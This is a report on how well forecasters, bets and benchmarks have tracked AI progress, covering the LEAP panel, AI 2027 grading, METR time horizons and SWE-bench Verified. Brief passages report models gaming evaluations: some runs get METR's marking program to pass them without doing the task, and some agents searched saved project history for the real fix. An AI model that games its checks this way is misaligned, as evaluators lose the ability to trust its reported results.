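Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run LEAP, a panel that answers new questions every month. It includes computer scientists, AI company staff, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, but actual results have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for 2026. The institute corrected the wording of one result in the panel's first report.

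The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of questions from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the round closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

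This looks less dramatic given that the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI systems had collectively solved. The forecast was still too low, but the gap of 19 percentage points is only about three problems.

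In a forecasting round that opened on 20 April 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes four out of five software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

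The panel had therefore allowed for only a few more minutes of progress in the rest of 2026. But Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview in April, so much of the jump had happened before METR measured it. The forecasters started from an outdated published figure, as the AI Digest survey's participants had with revenue. When progress is this fast, a starting figure that is a few months old can make a forecast too low even if the forecaster gets the growth rate right.

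The panel has also raised its average estimate of AI's importance. In this round, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The top of the scale, 10, is reserved for changes as great as the rise of humans. The experts' mean answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

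### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes the next few years in detail, with AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group included many dated figures so that it could later check the scenario against events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast real progress was compared with the scenario, which is more informative than a list of hits and misses.

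OpenAI's valuation is a simple example of how they work out the pace. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the actual pace was roughly one third of the scenario's. This estimate is crude because it uses whole months. Depending on the exact dates, the pace could be anywhere from 28% to 49%, and the authors' own figure was 44%.

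They did the same for other quantities and averaged the results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. They also thought AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

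That number depends heavily on the averaging method. Grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Grouping is sensible because computing power is only one part of progress, but the choice changes the result about as much as several months of news did. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the estimate to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. That estimate left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise since February doesn't come only from faster progress.

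A pace below 100% means that *AI 2027* was too fast, but forecasters in general could still have been too cautious, because the scenario was far more aggressive than nearly anything else published at the time. It was meant to describe the single most likely course of events, and its authors' median dates were later. If the world kept up even 70% of the scenario's pace, people who had dismissed it as science fiction were probably further from the truth than its authors were, at least about the years covered so far. The grades don't cover the rest of the story, in which AI automates research and progress becomes much faster.

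These forecasters have changed direction more than once. They moved their expected dates later during 2025, and had some reason to at the time. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been plausible arguments for very fast progress that year, with models succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time by then, but that this hadn't happened. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without the very large jumps that some had thought possible.

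In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would choose to keep for coding if it had to give up either the AI or its human software engineers.

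By November, the surprise was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, forecasters with a reputation for expecting too much were too cautious. But METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and the 80% was a guess. This is much weaker evidence than a revenue figure or a test score, which outsiders can check.

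### Who came closest

Todd compared how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

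He includes himself among those who were wrong. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He joined the LEAP panel that August.

| Question | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
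| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | A range that included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

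FrontierMath is the most striking of these. Todd expected AI to reach a score of 97% only in 2030, but it came close more than three years early. By his own count, three of his formal forecasts were within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Forecasts about famous open problems in mathematics, including his, underestimated progress by even more. Only his revenue forecast may turn out to have been too optimistic.

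Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When AI improves steadily, a low score may double at regular intervals, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points will guess much too low.

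Scores can't keep doubling on a test that ends at 100%, which may also explain part of the AI Digest results. Its forecasters were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, where scores started at 35% or less and had room to rise. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model already scored about 72%. With only five tests this is a guess, but it suggests that some apparent caution or hype comes from misjudging how the pace of improvement changes as scores approach the maximum.

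Todd's verdict on company leaders is compatible with the three misses that the AI Forecast Ledger gave them, because he measures how late their predictions were. But he worked out his six-to-18-month rule after seeing the results, from a period of unusually fast progress. The rule would have been a poor guide to Reid Hoffman's offer in 2023 to bet that hallucinations would be gone in three months.

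### What a beaten forecast leaves open

Researchers can score a forecast within a year or two only if somebody publishes the relevant number by then, so they ask a lot about benchmarks and revenue and rarely about whether a hospital or a law firm works better with AI. Tests that a computer can mark also make it easy for companies to train and compare their models, so these questions probably lean towards the areas where AI improves fastest. The record is more mixed in other areas. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that they were right.

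Any count made before the deadline also favours the view that forecasters were too cautious. The best score on a test can only go up, so a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Three of the five rows in Todd's comparison were beaten before their deadlines, while his $225 billion figure for revenue can't be checked until the end of December. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey have less of this problem, which is one reason to give them more weight, even though their participants answered questions about weaker models.

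Beating a forecast is also better evidence about the forecaster than about AI, because even very modest progress can beat a low enough forecast. If models score 94% on FrontierMath when Todd expected 32%, he clearly underestimated how well they would do on that test. How much the 94% shows about their ability to do a mathematician's work depends on the test, not on his forecast.

For the same reason, a good short-term record doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks to humanity. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could see where the test scores were heading, but they disagreed about what would follow from them, and no question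 due in 2025 could settle that.

Adjusting the latest panel forecast for past caution may overcorrect, because many forecasters know about their past errors and have already adjusted. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his two mistakes, by the end of 2025. But the LEAP panel had seen a year of low forecasts by April 2026, and its estimates for the end of that year were still nearly obsolete within three weeks. Before correcting a forecast for caution, it makes sense to check whether it started from the newest model or from an older one because the newest had not yet been measured.

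## Bets and written criteria: how far rules fixed in advance prevent disputes

Researchers could score the tournament and survey forecasts because the questions came with resolution criteria written in advance. Some people who bet on AI think that only such criteria can settle a claim. They argue that both sides adjust the standard once a result is in. An enthusiast counts a near miss as a success, and a doubter decides that the task never required much intelligence. A written criterion makes this harder, and a bet adds a small penalty for being wrong and a moment when somebody has to concede.

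In two well-documented bets, the losing side accepted the result, but the written rules needed changes along the way.

### The bet on image models

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object but often combined objects wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix most such errors. Vitor, one of his commenters, thought the errors showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, and that a real solution would need something close to general intelligence.

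Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten pictures for each. One prompt called for a stained glass picture set in a library, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten pictures had the scene "correct in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

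The terms covered nearly everything a good criterion needs, but a dispute still broke out within three months. In September 2022, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots, a substitution the original terms didn't mention. One prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as the farmer because he thought the substitution had made the task harder. In the same post, he gave DALL-E 2 no credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

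Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his professional evaluators look at the pictures. They accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail. The robot did not look much like a farmer, its surroundings did not look much like a cathedral, and its ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the original date.

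| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI's evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's evaluators |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

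The rule didn't prevent the argument in 2022, but it helped end it. The words "in every particular" gave the evaluators a standard to apply, and the 2025 deadline let Alexander back down without losing the bet.

Even with a written rule, people betting on the outcome had to guess how strict the judge would be. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether Chen would judge that a model had passed by the end of 2023. The community forecast was 90%, but the answer was no. DALL-E 3 had failed partly because it still didn't draw a bell on the llama's tail.

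ChatGPT 4o passed every prompt on its first try, a much stronger result than the bet required. If tries are independent, a model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten will still produce at least one correct picture in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and will pass three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time. The terms therefore tested whether a model could draw the scenes at all, but hardly tested how reliably it could do so. Alexander came to think that the evaluators had been right about the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

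Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet as written but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand and build wholes from their parts. Alexander himself had reported some evidence for this. When he asked ChatGPT 4o for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, it got some details wrong. He suspects the cause is a limit like that of human working memory, but admits he can't prove it.

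Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish a general ability. But the result also counts against Vitor's original argument, since errors that had seemed unfixable without an entirely new kind of AI disappeared within three years. The bet never covered whether the model "understands" the pictures, and both camps could keep their views on that.

### The olympiad gold medal

The second bet was about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in November 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

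Yudkowsky and Christiano bet what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had considered that outcome twice as likely as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano thought onlookers could reasonably adjust their trust in the two men by less than this, since neither had studied the question carefully.

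The AI Forecast Ledger lists the gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, but he never predicted that it would happen. He said the chance was at least 16%, so he may have thought it unlikely. His forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.71, was better than Christiano's, which scored about 0.85, but neither was good.

The exact conditions took years to settle. Yudkowsky and Christiano started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. Its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and left it out of his forecast. He also spoke of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Traders on a prediction market about the bet noticed the difference, and some argued in the comments that a new model could qualify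 by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest would count.

Before that contest, he posted a long list of conditions on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The table compares the main conditions with what the companies reported in July 2025.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software, hardware and settings all chosen before 15 July 2025, with no adjustment after seeing the problems | Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, and Christiano had said he would trust attempts made within a week |
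| Gold from complete solutions only, with no partial credit | Five of six problems solved completely, for 35 of 42 points, which was the gold cutoff |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | OpenAI reported two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Proofs in ordinary or formal language, with one final proof for each problem | OpenAI reported proofs in ordinary language |
| Open-source release, in the Grand Challenge but not in the bet | Not met |

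OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 points. The details of OpenAI's attempt come from a thread by Alexander Wei, one of its researchers, which Willison reproduced on his blog. The published evidence suggests the result met every condition of the bet, although outsiders have to take the companies' word that nobody adjusted the systems or picked the best of many attempts. Christiano had said beforehand that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He conceded, and the market resolved to "yes".

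If the two men had kept the open-source condition, Yudkowsky would have lost the bet despite the same 35-point score. Wei called OpenAI's system an experimental research model and said the company didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. The condition would have been clear and easy to check, but it would have made the bet depend on a company's release policy when the question was what AI could do.

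In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of another hard mathematics competition also questioned how much a gold medal would prove, because some years' problems suit machines. On the 2015 problems, a specialised program might have scored 35 points while having no chance on the last one. That worry applies less to the actual result, because OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. But an AI can win gold with one problem unsolved, as these systems did, so the medal doesn't settle Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem.

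### Measures that disappear and questions people misread

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecaster gave a 40% chance. The question had looked easy to settle, but OpenAI removed the category in April, as Epoch AI reports, so nobody could score it.

The wording was clear enough, but OpenAI, which supplied the measurement, was free to stop making it. We can't tell from the lack of a verdict how persuasive the models became. The survey's organisers could have written a fallback, such as asking a named outsider to apply OpenAI's last definition of "high" to its newest model. That would have taken more work, and forecasters would have had to trust the outsider.

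A missing measurement can also lead to a wrong verdict. In the sample from Bosse and colleagues, an expert found three questions without a valid answer. The AI judges had recognised only one of them and had answered the other two with a plain yes or no.

In another case the data existed, but people misread the question. The Forecasting Research Institute gave members of its expert panel, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in 2030, as the closest match to reality. The institute wrote in the panel's first report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the 23% was the share of panel members whom the average expert expected to choose "rapid".

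A share of votes can be very different from a probability. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 10% to report it if it doesn't, should expect an average share of 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1).

Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, spotted the mistake, and the blogger titotal analyzed its consequences. The institute corrected the report and argued that the error had little effect on the main findings. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the correction can't fix the answers, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

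The institute's odd wording was sensible in one respect, since people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. However, the institute had replaced the question readers cared about with one it could score, and then reported the result as if it answered the original. Titotal suggested asking both questions, the original to learn what experts believe and the scorable one to test their accuracy.

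### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

Even when everyone reads the criterion correctly, a headline can be broader than what the criterion measures. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a test called ForecastBench to compare how accurately AI systems and superforecasters predict real events. In February 2026, it published its panel's estimates of when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In a blog post, the institute used these estimates about one test to call superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

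Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed to the fuller report, where many of the people who expected an early AI win also doubted that it would mean much. Their reasons were that the human score came from a single round in 2024, that many questions rewarded looking up data, and that with enough systems taking the test, one might pass by luck. These doubts are consistent with expecting an early win, because they concern what the score measures. The blog post mentioned that forecasters disagreed about the milestone's significance but left out their reasons.

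In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the trend to parity, with a central estimate of November 2026. The panel's 2028 estimate was for AI beating superforecasters, so a tie in 2026 doesn't show that 2028 was too late.

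"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. With few enough questions, almost any two forecasters would be indistinguishable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also noted that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model could see, so a high score might partly reflect copying. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but the institute also admits that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

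A contest on Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by using current forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily explain a gap that small (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Professionals still held the top four places in the 2026 individual ranking. Overall, the evidence supports a rough tie on questions of this kind.

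### Clear questions and important ones

A tie between AI and top human forecasters on traditional questions may not tell a government much about whether to rely on AI forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats top humans on these questions, but lists other kinds on which researchers have yet to show this. These include questions about what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and whether the policy would be the cause. Once a government adopts a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened in the same country without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed and get definite answers, though only about the game.

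Criteria that are easier to judge are often less informative about what people want to know. Adding detail can help, but it also gives people more wording to argue over. Christiano needed hundreds of words to specify one exam. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that some traders in real-money markets look for places where the written criterion departs from its common-sense meaning and profit from the difference.

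A bet can be worded more simply if both sides trust the judge. Gwern could allow for the picture's yellow tint and rule that the basketball was red, even though the contract didn't define red. That was fine for a $100 bet between two people who had chosen him. It would be much harder to find a judge whose ruling on whether AI can replace a doctor would satisfy hospitals, doctors and the companies selling the system.

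Christiano also wrote down, before the result, what he would conclude from it, and more people who make bets could do the same. If an AI won gold, he expected to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He also listed several disagreements with Yudkowsky that the medal would have little bearing on. Alexander and Vitor's terms covered the prompts, the number of pictures and the judge, but not what a win would show about understanding, and Alexander and Marcus were still arguing about that in 2025.

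## Test scores and time horizons: when a higher number means a real gain

One result on one date settles a bet such as Alexander's. Many researchers would rather give every new model the same test for years and track the scores. They argue that this shows progress better than opinion does, because people's opinions of AI depend on which model they last tried and what they tried it on. On a benchmark, every model does the same tasks and is marked by the same rule, so anyone can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one without relying on memories of the older one.

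Most benchmarks are limited by a maximum score of 100%. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum because it expresses a model's score as a length of human working time. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that assessment but disputes the conclusions people draw from the time horizon.

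### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR describes the current version on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. If several succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which one slow worker raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. If there is no usable time, METR's staff or outside experts estimate one.

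METR runs the model several times on each of about 230 tasks, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs because a model sometimes gets the program to pass it without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It plots success against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. The formula can be written as

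p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are two numbers that METR chooses to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

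Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of 15 hours and a slope of 0.86, its 80% horizon is 15 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 3 hours. With a steeper slope of 1.5, it would be about 6 hours. The 50% horizon is typically about five times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found this ratio in 2025, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

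A 15-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 15 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict the result much better than they could from the horizon alone.

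### The latest horizons, and what happens when the tasks run out

In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, even though she now works at METR. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for the early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

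The intervals are so wide because few of the tasks were still hard for the models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. With five tasks, one more success changes the pass rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, but the two models are somewhat easier to compare than this suggests, because both attempted the same tasks and share much of the error.

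METR responded with longer tasks. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These are the most recent figures, but the human times behind them are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. Measured times were already scarce in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, where only five of the 31 longest tasks had them.

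### How far the figures depend on the analysis

In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter, then published an analysis of how much other reasonable choices in its calculations would matter. The table shows the effects on Opus 4.6 or, in the last two rows, on the best models in general.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
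|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The shape of the curve explains why, in the third row, a model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower score. When a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to account for them, and a flatter curve reaches the 50% line further to the right. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. Part of the fivefold gap between the two horizons may therefore come from the formula.

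The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two workers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The only possible bias it couldn't test for was that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers.

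In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the original paper, METR pointed out that even a tenfold error in its time horizons would change the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only about two years. This supports the argument that the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, and at the time each doubling took about seven months. At the latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the same error would shift the date by only a year. The argument works if the horizons are off by the same factor for short and long tasks. If METR overestimates the length of week-long tasks more than that of one-hour tasks, the recent part of the trend will look too steep.

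Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in ability, which would make the later progress more impressive than the straight line on the chart suggests.

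### SWE-bench Verified

Even an accurately measured score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the ability people infer from it. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example.

Researchers led by a group at Princeton University published the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real open-source Python project. The model receives the project's code and a user's description of a bug, and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests the model hasn't seen, and the fix is accepted if they all pass.

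Some tasks were impossible to solve fairly. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. The reviewers found descriptions too vague to act on and tests that would reject a correct fix. OpenAI discarded about two thirds of the reviewed tasks and published 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33% of the new one with a similar setup, so the score roughly doubled because the tasks had changed.

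Companies advertised their scores on the cleaned-up version of the benchmark with each new coding model, and the best score had reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the benchmark's maintainers confirmed that some agents had searched the project's saved history, where they could find the fix that human programmers later made. The maintainers removed those records from the test environment.

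In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the coding benchmark it had helped create, and advised other companies to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full benchmark. Some tests required the repair to be written in a particular way that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If correct repairs failed on all the faulty tasks, a perfect and honest programmer would score about 84%, only slightly above the best published score.

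OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original repairs or details of the descriptions for some tasks, so they must have seen this material in training. The projects are public and popular, so this could easily have happened by accident. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected how much of the test a model had already seen. It had a commercial interest in dropping a benchmark on which Anthropic was narrowly ahead, but its evidence also cast doubt on its own scores.

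Leaked answers raise a score and bad tests lower it, so nobody can correct the 80.9% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A rise of a few points near the top is very weak evidence of better programming ability, because many of the remaining tasks are faulty. The much larger rise before that is harder to attribute to these faults, because the same models also improved on tasks that METR had kept private.

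In 2025, METR also checked its time-horizon trend by repeating the analysis on SWE-bench Verified. The time horizon on those tasks doubled in under three months, much faster than on METR's own tasks. This confirmed the direction of the trend, but some of the extra speed could be due to training aimed at a popular test, or to the human times, which were estimates for these tasks.

Training aimed at a test can bring real improvement and isn't necessarily cheating. A company can build thousands of similar exercises, reward the model for passing them and produce a model that is better at repairing Python projects. But this doesn't mean the model has improved as much at designing software or talking to customers, which the exercises didn't cover.

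### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a fair test with no leaks leaves out much of what makes work difficult. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success that a program can check. Real jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than with what someone who knows the project could do. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of a program.

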